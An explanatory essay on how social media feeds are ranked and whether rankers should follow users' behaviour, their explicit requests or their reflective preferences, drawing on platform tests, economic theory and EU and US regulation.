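# Stated, revealed and reflective preferences in feed ranking: whose wishes should count when users ask for control

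## What a feed ranker predicts, and three things "what users want" can mean

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening an app such as Instagram, TikTok or X. On the large platforms, software called a recommender system picks a few posts for each person from a very large stock and puts them in order. These systems learn mostly from engagement, which is measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and the length of a visit. Critics have long complained that people click on many things they do not care for, and many platforms now also let users say what they would like to see. But a person's behaviour, requests and considered judgement can conflict, so anyone who builds a feed to give people "what they want" has to rely on one of these or some mixture.

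### How a feed is made

Platforms keep most of their ranking code private, but the general design is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blogs, papers by platform staff, press investigations and leaked documents, and found much the same four stages across platforms.

Automated moderation filters first remove posts that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. This step usually treats all users alike, while the later steps depend on who is looking at the feed. Millions of posts may still remain, too many to examine closely, so a quick, rough step called candidate generation picks out about 500 that the user might plausibly care about. If the feed consists mainly of accounts she follows, the candidates are mostly their new posts. In other feeds, a small model that needs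 little computation picks them, often one trained to imitate the larger model used in the next stage.

That next stage, ranking, gives each candidate a ranking score and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. Because the system scores each post separately, the top of the list can fill up with ten posts about the same quarrel. To reduce such repetition, the system re-ranks the posts based on the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, has penalised successive posts by the same author. A separate recommender supplies the advertisements.

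X is the most detailed public example because it has released much of the code for its default "For You" feed. As X (2026) describes it, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and accounts she doesn't, drops those containing words she has muted, and scores the rest. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post explaining the code X released in August 2026, reports that a typical request gathers a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case a final visibility check removes some posts. An author's second post in the list keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.

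### The ranking score

For each candidate, machine-learning models estimate how likely this user is to like the post, comment on it or share it, and how long she will spend looking at it. They base the estimates on past behaviour, both her own and that of people who have behaved like her. The system then multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, reproduces a simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues, where P stands for "the probability of":

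Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment, a 1% chance of a share and an expected viewing time of 0.2 minutes scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.80, or 1.06. Three quarters of that score comes from viewing time, the only one of the four that the user can supply without deciding to do anything. If the post also has a 10% chance of being clickbait, the penalty subtracts 1 point and leaves 0.06.

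The penalties concern the post rather than the user's likely reaction to it, and they are one reason Thorburn and colleagues can say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Other reasons are that platforms re-rank posts for variety and that some systems also predict how a user would answer a survey question about a post, such as whether it was worth her time. Still, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and former industry staff, counts maximising predicted engagement among the most prevalent designs in the industry. The report points out that platforms funded by advertising have an incentive to do this, because more time spent means more revenue.

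Real weights look stranger than the simplified ones. Twitter, now X, was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* called "a big deal". Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) reports that in the August 2026 version, copying a post's link had a weight of 20, while a reply, a quotation and a share by direct message had weights of 5 each, following the author 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The negative weights were much larger in magnitude. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists −234 for reporting a post, about −59 for muting its author, −43 for tapping "not interested" and −31 for blocking.

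The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of what other people have done, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are also rare, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a viewer will report a post lowers the post's score by 0.023 points, roughly what a 5% chance of a like adds. By December 2026, on one user's reading of the newest code (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*), the weight for "not interested" had changed to −55.72 and the weight for a like to 0.708. The public code is also incomplete, because X held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules (Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

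The ranking system already uses a user's stated wishes in two ways, though neither lets her ask for more of something. If she mutes a word, the system removes posts containing it before scoring the rest. If she taps "not interested", her tap becomes an example of a behaviour that the model tries to predict for later posts, along with likes and replies.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

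The engagement terms in the score predict what a user will do. Treating those predictions as a measure of what the user wants assumes that people's actions show what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's actions a *revealed preference*. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to infer preferences from choices. On a feed, these choices are small, such as whether to watch or scroll on, and whether to click.

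A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, when asked or when using a control. It can be a judgement on one post, such as a star rating or a tap on "show less". It can also be a *request*, a wish about the whole feed that the user addresses to the ranking system, such as "less celebrity gossip". Often users can express a request only through the buttons for single posts. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which presents a browser extension for steering YouTube's short videos, describes users pressing these buttons repeatedly and guessing at the effect. The effect is hard to predict because ten taps against ten celebrity videos could mean less gossip, less of one particular celebrity, or no more videos in which people shout.

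A *reflective preference* is what a person wants, or would want, after considering their goals, their values and the effects of the feed. Barua and colleagues distinguish it from a stated preference because people cannot always give one when asked; it forms as they think about what they have been watching and why.

The words "or would want" matter because a reflective preference can be actual or hypothetical. A user may have looked back over a month of evenings and concluded that she would rather have heard more from her friends. She can report that preference, and once she does, it is also a stated preference. Or she may never have thought about the matter, and the claim is only about what she would conclude if she did. Franklin and colleagues discuss hypothetical preferences of this kind as *idealized*, meaning the ones a person would have with rational reflection, full information, no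 pressure and enough time. Someone else has to estimate these preferences, and may get them wrong or mistake their own opinions for the user's.

Moehring and colleagues place preferences on two separate scales, one from impulsive to deliberative and the other from inferred to stated, although they expect stated preferences to lie nearer the deliberative end. Bookmarking a long article, for example, is behaviour from which a ranker can infer a preference, but it is fairly deliberate. A user who taps "not interested" is stating a preference, but may be doing so out of irritation that passes by the next post.

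### One user, three posts

Suppose a user tells her feed that she wants more woodworking and less celebrity gossip. The system has to rank three posts. Post A is about a feud between two celebrities, post B is a woodworking lesson, and post C is news from a friend. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Match to her request | Glad afterwards to have seen it |
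|---|---|---|---|
| A: celebrity feud | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B: woodworking lesson | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C: friend's news | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Resulting order | A-C-B | B-C-A | C-B-A |

Ranking by revealed preference puts the feud first and the lesson last. Ranking by her request reverses that order. Ranking by the last column, a stand-in for her reflective preference, puts the friend's news first. It is only a stand-in because being glad an hour later is a judgement on one post, and more thought might overturn it. Post C matches her request poorly because she did not mention friends. Perhaps she does not care about them, but more likely she assumed their news would keep coming.

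No weighted average of the first two columns, what she does and what she asked for, produces the third order, because none puts her friend (C) first. C overtakes A only when the match to her request makes up more than half of the score, and by then B is far ahead of C.

The three standards often agree. A keen woodworker will watch a good lesson to the end, ask for more like it and be glad of the time spent, so the lesson ranks highly by all three. The standards can conflict for several reasons, and these do not all count against the same standard.

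Impulse is a familiar reason why watch time may not show what a user wants. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds, and lists six possible explanations. She may enjoy such videos and want more. The video may have caught her eye even though she has no preference between the two. It may have caught her eye even though she thinks it a waste of time and would have liked the skipped one better, or thinks both a waste of time and would rather see something else. She may have been talking to her spouse, or she may have watched because she hated the video. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown objects that such signals miss second-order desires, the desires people have about their own desires.

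Some field evidence suggests that the last of these possibilities matters. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users about their basic values and compared each person's "For You" feed with posts from the accounts they followed. X was more likely to boost a post into the "For You" feed if it conflicted with the user's values than if it matched them. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, replied that this finding was out of date. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he blamed the reply predictor, which had learned from angry replies, and said that X had since given extra weight to replies between friends. In the August code, the reply weight is 20 instead of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other.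 The study also doesn't show that users would rather not see the conflicting posts, since someone may want to know about a post that offends her values.

Habit can look just like impulse in the data. Our user may open gossip every night because she has done so for years, without feeling strongly drawn to it or having any view about it. Franklin and colleagues also note that people do not always give their true preferences when asked, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. A person may ask for woodworking because it sounds better than what she enjoys. Requests are often vague, too. For example, it may be unclear whether "gossip" includes a friend's news that a mutual acquaintance is getting divorced.

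Goals also change. She finishes the bookcase and loses interest in joints, but her request stays on file. The feed may have contributed to the change. Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes before preference and helps to create it, so a recommender that steers what people do can alter what they want. Such a preference shift complicates even cases where clicks, requests and reflection agree. After a year of celebrity feuds, she might click on them, ask for them and, on reflection, be glad of them, but we could still ask whether the feed had created her taste rather than discovered it.

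For now, though, the three columns give different orders, and she has asked for control. Which order should she get? B-C-A follows her request. C-B-A gives her what she would be happier to have seen, but it means second-guessing a request she has just made. Someone who thinks her clicks are better evidence of what she wants than her words, or than anyone's theory of her better judgement, will defend A-C-B.

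## The case for ranking by what users do

The case for still showing the woodworker the celebrity feud first is that what she does with her evenings is the best evidence anyone has of what she wants, and that nobody else is entitled to overrule it. One can accept this argument without thinking that gossip is good for her. Its first half comes from economics, where it originally had a narrower purpose.

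### Samuelson's theory

Before Samuelson's 1938 proposal, economists explained purchases by assuming that people maximise utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could measure. They also assumed that the more coffee a person has, the less cake she will give up for another cup. This is plausible, but it is also a claim about her mind. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that needed only prices and purchases.

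A shopper who buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more reveals that she prefers x to y. Samuelson's condition requires her to be consistent, so if she buys y on another occasion, x must cost more than y at the new prices. If p is the first set of prices and q is the second, then p·x ≥ p·y implies q·x > q·y.

Suppose coffee costs 2 and cake costs 1, and she spends 10 on four coffees and two cakes. Two coffees and six cakes would also have cost 10, so she prefers the first basket. If the two prices then swap and she buys two coffees and six cakes for 14, she has broken the condition, because the first basket would now have cost only 8. Economists later proved that a shopper who satisfies a somewhat stronger condition, which also covers chains of comparisons, behaves exactly as if she were maximising some utility function. The theory only describes a pattern in her purchases, so concluding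 that they are good for her requires a further assumption.

The theory also assumes that she knows what she is choosing from. In a shop, prices and her budget determine what else she could buy, but on a feed she chooses between watching one post and scrolling on to something she has not seen. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024), a paper on public debate online, defines revealed preferences as choices among the options a person notices. If woodworking lessons never reach her feed, her behaviour cannot show that she would have liked them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) also raises this problem.

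Even the post in front of her is partly unknown to her until she reads it. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a way to collect people's beliefs about films before they choose one. It treats films as experience goods, meaning that people learn a film's value only by watching it. In its model, she picks the item with the highest expected utility given the recommendation, E[u(x) | r], so her tap on the feud depends on what the headline led her to expect as well as on her tastes.

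This objection is much weaker when a user repeats a behavior. One tap proves little, but a user who has opened a hundred posts about celebrity feuds has a fair idea of what the next one will contain. If she stays to the end, she has also acted on more than the headline. A ranker that shows her different posts on different nights learns about a wider range of posts than she saw on any one night, though still only about the posts it showed her.

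### Why behaviour is attractive data

One reason to rank by what users do is that behavioural data is plentiful. An hour of twenty-second videos yields 180 observations of whether a person stayed or left, without her having to answer any questions. Evidence of how much she valued the videos is much scarcer. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a theoretical paper on what goes wrong when platforms optimise what they can measure, calls engagement a crude proxy for utility but acknowledges that platforms rarely have data on utility itself. A crude measure for every user and every post may well be more useful than a careful one from the few people who answer surveys.

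Behaviour is useful evidence of what people want partly because it takes time. A user who watches a ten-minute lesson on dovetail joints could have spent those ten minutes on something else, but she can tell a survey that she loves woodworking without giving up any time for it. People may also ask for what sounds good, and they have less reason to pretend when they are scrolling than when they are answering an interviewer. However, one more short video takes little time, and she may not feel the effect until later, perhaps when she is tired the next morning. Time spent is therefore better evidence of a preference when the person notices that she is spending it.

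According to Franklin and colleagues, many platforms dropped systems that used people's ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well than past behaviour did. But earlier clicks have an obvious advantage in predicting later clicks, so this result does not show which signal better tracks what people value. A recommender can also improve its predictions by making its users more predictable, a possibility that *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

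Better evidence comes from a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises. They compared personalised rankings with a uniform order based on bestsellers, and estimated consumer surplus, which is the value people get from what they buy beyond what they pay for it. Personalisation produced substantial gains, though much larger ones for some people than others. So ranking by predicted choice can benefit people by an economist's measure of welfare. However, economists infer consumer surplus itself from choices, and the measure works best where goods have prices. Users give a feed their attention rather than money, and they aren't told in advance how much attention the next post will take.

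### Who may overrule a click

According to the anti-paternalist argument, a platform that hides posts for a user's own good treats a matter of taste as a matter of competence. This argument does not depend on the quality of the data. Suppose an engineer decides that the woodworker would be happier reading less gossip. He has never met her, and he does not know that she and her sister discuss the feud on the phone every Sunday. He is likely to judge her evenings by how he likes to spend his own. Even if he is right about her, she is an adult and may waste an hour if she likes.

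Birchtree's blog post *Revealed preference for donuts* gives a counterexample. A child who can have a doughnut or a strawberry will usually take the doughnut, but no sensible parent concludes that the child should no longer be offered fruit. Parents have an authority over children that Instagram lacks over adults, but in both cases someone else decides what to offer. A feed narrows the options before the user does anything, so its designers cannot simply let her choose. At most they can try to pick what she would have picked, and her past behaviour is one guide to that.

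Facebook has also used this argument to resist giving users more control. ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021) relays the Washington Post's reading of internal Facebook documents, in which the company defended its ranking partly out of a "paternalistic conviction" that its software knew what users wanted better than they did. Facebook relied on engagement data to justify its resistance, so a principle against overruling people's choices became a reason to deny them a choice. Whether this harmed users depends on what happened when Facebook and Instagram turned ranking off.

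### What happened when platforms turned ranking off

The usual alternative in these tests is a chronological feed, which lists posts from newest to oldest. In 2014, an internal Facebook report titled "Feed ranking is good" summarized tests of letting users turn the algorithm off. According to the Washington Post passage that Birchtree quotes, those users spent less time in their feeds, posted and interacted less, and eventually logged in less often. The report's author concluded that without ranking "Facebook would probably be shrinking".

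In a May 2018 presentation, a Facebook employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because usage fell immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off.

A test from February 2018 complicates this. According to the reporter Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), a Facebook researcher all but switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement fell and people hid 50% more posts, but they spent more time scrolling and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more money. These users also saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. Their unranked feed was therefore quite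 different from a list of the latest posts by people they had chosen to follow.

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said in a question-and-answer session reported by Social Media Today that the company had tested a following-only feed several times. Some people were happy with it and others forgot they were in the test. But by his account, people overall used Instagram less and less over time, and their average reported satisfaction kept falling. Their friends then received fewer likes, comments and messages from them, and began to use the app less too.

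Mosseri gave more detail to Australian journalists in September 2026, when the government was proposing to make platforms offer an off switch. He said engagement falls by as much as 50% without the algorithm. Infobae's *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios "acabarán saturados de contenido"* (2026) reports that Instagram asks people every day how satisfied they are with the app and whether particular posts were worth their time. Mosseri said scores on both questions also drop steeply without the algorithm. He explained that companies have the resources to post far more often than ordinary people, so they fill a feed sorted by time. *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (Schoon, 2026) quotes him as saying that creators get drowned out and "your friends get drowned out even more".

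When Mosseri ran Facebook's news feed, the company spent months testing one feed for friends and family and another for companies, celebrities and the press, in countries including Bolivia, Cambodia and Serbia. It ended the test in March 2018. Here too, Mosseri said, people in surveys were less satisfied with the posts they saw (Vanian, 2018).

Outside researchers have published one large test, run with Meta's cooperation. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. About 40,000 people volunteered after seeing invitations in their feeds, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023). For three months, from September to December, some volunteers had chronological feeds while a comparison group kept the usual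 ranking.

The people with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. In their Facebook feeds, political content rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, and both kinds rose on Instagram too. Their Facebook feeds also had less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge over the three months.

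This is the firmest evidence that removing ranking reduces use, because it comes from a published study that assigned people to their feeds. It is much weaker evidence about whether people were worse off. The study was mainly about political attitudes, and the unranked feeds had fewer slurs, which most people would count as an improvement, but more untrustworthy news, which few would. The participants were also volunteers, who may differ from people who would never join such a study.

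### What less use can show

A fall in use doesn't necessarily mean that users are worse off. People tend to leave a worse feed sooner, but they also leave sooner when they find what they came for. The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* points out that the people who drafted Australia's proposed law regard time on the platform as part of the harm, so they would see the drop Mosseri warned about as a success.

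In the Facebook test of February 2018, people spent more time scrolling. The researcher took this as a sign that the feed had become worse, because people had to hunt for anything interesting. Mosseri treats less time on Instagram as a sign that the feed has become worse. Both may be right about their own tests, but if so, time alone cannot distinguish a good feed from a bad one, and another measure is needed.

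In the Facebook test that measure was the extra posts users hid, which is at least behaviour, but on Instagram it was surveys. The Next Web fairly objects that Mosseri gave no figures on wellbeing, regret or how people feel afterwards, though asking whether a post was worth one's time comes close to the last. His satisfaction scores are the best evidence in the whole case that users lose something without ranking, but he got them by asking people, so a defender of behaviour who dismisses surveys as posturing cannot use them. Perhaps people answer "are you satisfied?" more honestly than "what would you like to see?" because the first question gives them less chance to look cultured. That seems plausible to me as a general point about survey design, but anyone who argues this accepts that some stated preferences deserve weight.

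Another weakness of the company tests is that outsiders know them only from leaked summaries and executives' remarks. Mosseri gave no sample sizes, test lengths or figure for the drop in satisfaction, and "as much as 50%" is the top of a range. He was speaking at an event to promote Instagram's own controls, while a government considered imposing others. His account may still be true, and Guess and colleagues confirm the part about use. But nobody outside the company can check the satisfaction results, which matter most to the argument.

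The test results are also averages across everyone in the test, so they don't justify withholding the following-only feed from the group Mosseri mentions who liked it. Low use of the existing chronological option in Australia is weak evidence of a revealed preference for ranking. Mosseri put the share of Australians who use it in the low single digits. Samuelson's shopper knew which goods were available, but Mosseri blamed the low figure on people not knowing about the option. Infobae also notes that in Australia the app returns to the ranked feed each time a user closes and reopens it.

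Not every dissatisfied user wants a chronological feed. In a Scimex comment on the Australian draft, an expert objects that an all-or-nothing switch ignores people who would like some recommendations alongside the accounts they follow. The writer of the doughnut post likes chronological order when he checks an app every hour, but after a weekend away he faces 1,000 posts and wishes software would pick out the ones he would care about. The woodworker asked for fewer feuds and more joinery, and sorting by time gives her neither. These tests compare ranking by predicted engagement with hardly any ranking, so they only support ranking posts in some way. A feed ranked by the woodworker's request could also push the brands down.

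The effects on friends make the results even harder to interpret. If a person on a following-only feed sends fewer likes, her friends may post less, and her own feed then gets duller for a reason unrelated to the order of the posts. A platform may reasonably care about this. Mosseri called it an "interesting tension" between what one person might prefer and what happens when a whole community gets it. But this effect doesn't show that she was wrong about what she wanted to see.

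Years of ranking have also shaped the friend lists behind the chronological feeds in these tests. The Facebook employee who asked whether ranking was good argued that keeping a bad friendship takes almost no effort when the software hides posts from people with whom one has little in common. A friend request, in the employee's words as quoted by Cameron and colleagues, no longer means "I care about you" but "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". When ranking is turned off, posts from all those acquaintances appear at once. Over a few years, people might prune their lists and enjoy the result, or companies might post even more often and spoil it. A test on a small share of users cannot show which would happen. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about Guess and colleagues' experiment, which could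 not capture how ranking changes what people post.

### Sen's objection

Better tests would answer some of these doubts, but not one raised by the economist Amartya Sen. In work from the 1970s, including the essay *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that economists were using "preference" to mean both the pattern in a person's choices and whatever makes her better off. Using the word only for the pattern implies nothing about her welfare, and choices alone cannot establish what makes her better off, because people choose for many reasons.

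One of those reasons is what Sen called commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick and you act to stop it, you may be relieving your own distress. If it doesn't make you feel worse but you act because you think it is wrong, you are acting from commitment, and you may knowingly leave yourself worse off. An observer would see the same action in both cases. On a feed, a user might read every post by a grieving friend because she thinks she ought to. The ranker records strong engagement with posts about grief and may then show her more of them from strangers.

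Motive even affects whether choices look consistent. Sen later gave the example of a polite dinner guest who takes no apple when only one is left in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. Her choice between an apple and nothing reverses because of an apple she doesn't take. Her choices look inconsistent until we know she is being polite, which we can't learn from the record of what she took.

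The best reply is to concede that choice and welfare differ, and to treat choice as fallible evidence of welfare that improves as more choices are observed. If the guest is at home alone with one apple, her behaviour will show whether she likes apples. Likewise, a platform can check whether a user hides strangers' posts about grief or comes back the next day. This reply works well against Sen's examples, because different motives eventually lead to different behaviour. It works less well for a user who returns every night and wishes she did not, a case that later models of impulsive use cover formally.

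Behaviour also can't settle how much a hidden post should count against ten minutes of watching. The ranking score needs a number for each, and someone has to choose those numbers. A company can choose the ones that best predict whether people will still be using the app in a year, but that assumes staying is good for them. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на Инстаграм*, Mosseri himself says that ranking ends up over-optimising what Instagram can measure and undervaluing what is harder to measure.

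A defender can instead make the anti-paternalist argument that the feed should follow the woodworker's choices because they are hers, whether or not they are good for her. But she also made a choice when she opened the settings and asked for less gossip, and it was probably more deliberate than her tap on the feud. The defender still has to explain why the tap should count for more than the request.

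## The case for ranking by what users ask for

When the woodworker opens the post about the feud, she is choosing to read that post, not to see more like it later. A ranker that learns from engagement will still treat her tap as a reason to show her more. When she asks for less gossip, she is directly choosing what her feed will show in the future. Anyone who wants to follow her choices because they are hers therefore has a better reason to follow the request than the tap.

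That argument rests on her authority. A second rests on her knowledge, because people know things about their aims that their behaviour does not show. A third is that she can read, correct and withdraw a request, which she usually cannot do with a system's guess about her. An objection to one of these arguments often does not affect the others.

### Authority over one's own attention

A waiter who takes an order for soup brings soup, even if the customer spent longer looking at the steak. She might enjoy the steak more, but she has told him what she wants, and the choice is hers. On this view, a user's request is an instruction, so it counts even if it is poor evidence of her welfare. The woodworker is entitled to spend her attention on lessons she finds dull, for a bookcase she will never finish.

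The argument allows people to choose badly, so evidence of bad choices does not refute it. But a user's authority covers only what she attends to, not what other people may post or what a company has to carry. A company can decline to offer an option and say so, which is different from accepting a user's request and then showing her something else.

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) made an early case of this kind for recommender systems in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*. By "behaviorism" they meant that builders preferred clicks to ratings, judged changes by A/B tests (which give different users different versions and compare what they do), and ignored users' stated preferences when these disagreed with their behaviour. Against this, they cite the physicist Ursula Franklin's idea of reciprocity, the give and take of people talking face to face as equals. Without it, users can only take or leave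 what they get. A team that counts clicks has also decided what a good recommendation is, and users can dispute that decision if they have a say.

Mosseri made a similar complaint about his own industry in a June 2026 statement, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. He recalls that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow. Then the main feeds filled with recommended posts from strangers, on YouTube in 2016, on Instagram in stages from 2020, and on X and Threads in 2023. Following accounts "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape a feed, and the system learned from what people tapped and watched but gave them no way to tell it what they wanted. He thinks this explains part of people's unease about social media.

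Mosseri says people clearly value the recommendations themselves, and he does not regret them. His remedy is a feature also called Your Algorithm, which lists the topics Instagram has inferred that a user likes and lets her add or remove some. He says he believes giving people this power is in Instagram's "best interest as a business". He may well be right, but this reason makes his support conditional. The company gains if people who steer their feeds stay longer, but he has given no reason to expect Instagram to keep the feature prominent if they find what they came for and leave.

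The feature also limits what users can ask for. According to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026), the most popular comments on a later post by Mosseri asked for a feed of the people users follow. Instagram had offered them a choice of topics. Mosseri says the company is working on requests for people, moods and types of content. But if the company decides which requests users can make, it keeps much of the authority that this argument gives to users.

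### Aims that behaviour does not show

Netflix has long judged its recommender by whether people watch its films. Ekstrand and Willemsen recall a 2014 talk in which Neil Hunt pointed out that this measure cannot distinguish viewers who get value from the service from those who are addicted to it, since both watch a great deal.

Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations when a user says one thing and does another. She may not understand her own desires, in which case a recommender does well to ignore her words and learn from her behaviour. Or she may dislike her behaviour and want to change it, in which case a recommender that learns from it will reinforce what she is trying to stop. Her clicks can look the same in both cases, so the obvious way to find out which applies is to ask her.

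Another possibility is that the woodworker enjoys the feuds but wants fewer of them, because she already hears plenty of gossip from her sister on Sundays. Her taps and her request would then both be sincere, and neither would be a mistake, since she asked for fewer feuds rather than none.

The case for asking users what they want is clearest when they are trying to change. Ekstrand and Willemsen's examples include eating better food, using less energy, broadening one's taste in music, and escaping a social feed full of "hate-reads", posts that people read because they dislike them. They use a psychological model that divides changing a habit into five stages, from not yet thinking about it to keeping up the change. A suggestion that helps someone who is just starting to change a habit may be useless or harmful to someone who has already broken it. They also describe a system that orders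 energy-saving measures by difficulty so that it can suggest ones within a person's reach. Turning off the lights, for example, ranks as much easier than buying an efficient washing machine. Past behaviour helps to show where a person is on such a scale but gives little evidence of where she hopes to get to.

Ekstrand and Willemsen offer an argument and a list of research questions, with little experimental evidence. They cite one news recommender, Buzzr, that gave more useful results when it drew on the feeds a person had subscribed to than on a broader pool. They also report Xavier Amatriain's view, based on his experience at Netflix, that behavioural signals beat explicit ones "almost always", and they accept that this holds for many film and shopping services. They concede that users may not know what they want until they have an idea to react to. Their argument therefore supports asking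 people whose goals differ from their habits, but it gives much less reason to ask someone who only wants a good film tonight.

### Checking a request and taking it back

The woodworker can read, reword or delete the request "less celebrity gossip", whereas the system's estimate that she will enjoy the next feud depends on thousands of numbers inside a model. Mosseri's statement explains that ranking systems represent posts as coordinates on a map, where similar posts lie close together, and that until recently nobody could read the map. Large language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words, which is how Instagram can show users a list of topics.

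This makes the contrast less sharp, because users can now correct some inferences too. If the woodworker finds "celebrity feuds" in her list, she can remove it. But the list covers only part of what the system has learned. It may also have learned that she stays longer on videos where people shout, and if no listed topic matches that pattern, she has no entry to remove.

A request also gives her a standard to hold the company to. If she asks for less gossip and five of the next ten posts are gossip, she can see that something went wrong. When a feed follows only her behaviour, the company can answer any complaint by saying that the feed reflects what she does.

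The drawback is that an outdated request stays in effect until she remembers to withdraw it, whereas a ranker that learns from behaviour will detect within days that she has started skipping joinery lessons.

### European law

A law can protect stated preferences to very different degrees. It can require a platform to offer an option, set the default for people who choose nothing, or require the platform to do what a user has asked. Most laws presented as giving users control do one of the first two.

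Pinsent Masons explain that Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change them. If a platform has several options, it must also allow users to "select and to modify at any time their preferred option", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Users must be able to reach this control directly and easily from the part of the app where the ranking happens. Article 27 does not require platforms to offer several options, but Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer at least one that is not based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to work out what someone is likely to want.

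These articles protect a stated preference about which ranking system to use, but they don't give the woodworker any way to ask for joinery. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* objects to such options for a similar reason and argues that lawmakers should require more precise controls instead.

A Dutch case shows that a feed option can be of little use if the app does not keep the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, sued Meta over the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. It complained that Meta hid the option behind a logo, that users who chose it lost direct access to features such as direct messages, and that the app returned to Meta's own feed each time they opened it (Bits of Freedom, 2025). On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. It ordered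 the company to make the option easy to find and to keep a Dutch user's choice when she moves to another part of the app or closes and reopens it.

On the court's reasoning, ordinary behaviour in an app cannot cancel a user's explicit choice. A user has to act deliberately to choose the non-profiled feed, so the court would not accept that moving between sections of the app was "a deliberate choice to undo that selection" (quoted in Fabbri, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). The court also held that making people choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, and it did not ask whether the profiled feed would have served them better.

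Meta argued that any order should lapse after the Dutch elections that month, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users still could not see them in mid-March. According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta dropped its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing and contested only points such as urgency and timing. The appeal court upheld the order in March and raised the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which can review how the lower courts applied the law but will not reassess the facts. The Supreme Court had not ruled when Fabbri wrote at the end of July.

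The order applies only in the Netherlands. Meta maintains that the matter belongs to the European Commission and other regulators, and Fabbri notes that the Commission has issued no official interpretation of Article 27. Dutch users can choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological list of posts from accounts they follow. The woodworker can now make a lasting choice between these two feeds, although she asked for neither.

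### American laws and bills

Minnesota came close to requiring platforms to follow users' requests. The March 2024 version of the bill that became the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) would have required ranking systems to promote posts that match a user's "expressed preferences" and that a varied set of other users rate as high quality. It would also have barred platforms from promoting posts unrelated to those preferences to maximise engagement, such as putting a feud first just because people click on it. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, objected that the bill's requirements would give Minnesotans a worse experience than other Americans.

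The Minnesota Legislature dropped the duty but kept the definition. *325M.31 Definitions* defines an expressed preference as a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous" indication of what a user wants. A platform cannot infer one from time spent, comments or reshares, or obtain one through a manipulative design. The word "considered" brings the definition somewhat closer to reflective preference, so an angry tap on "not interested" might not qualify.

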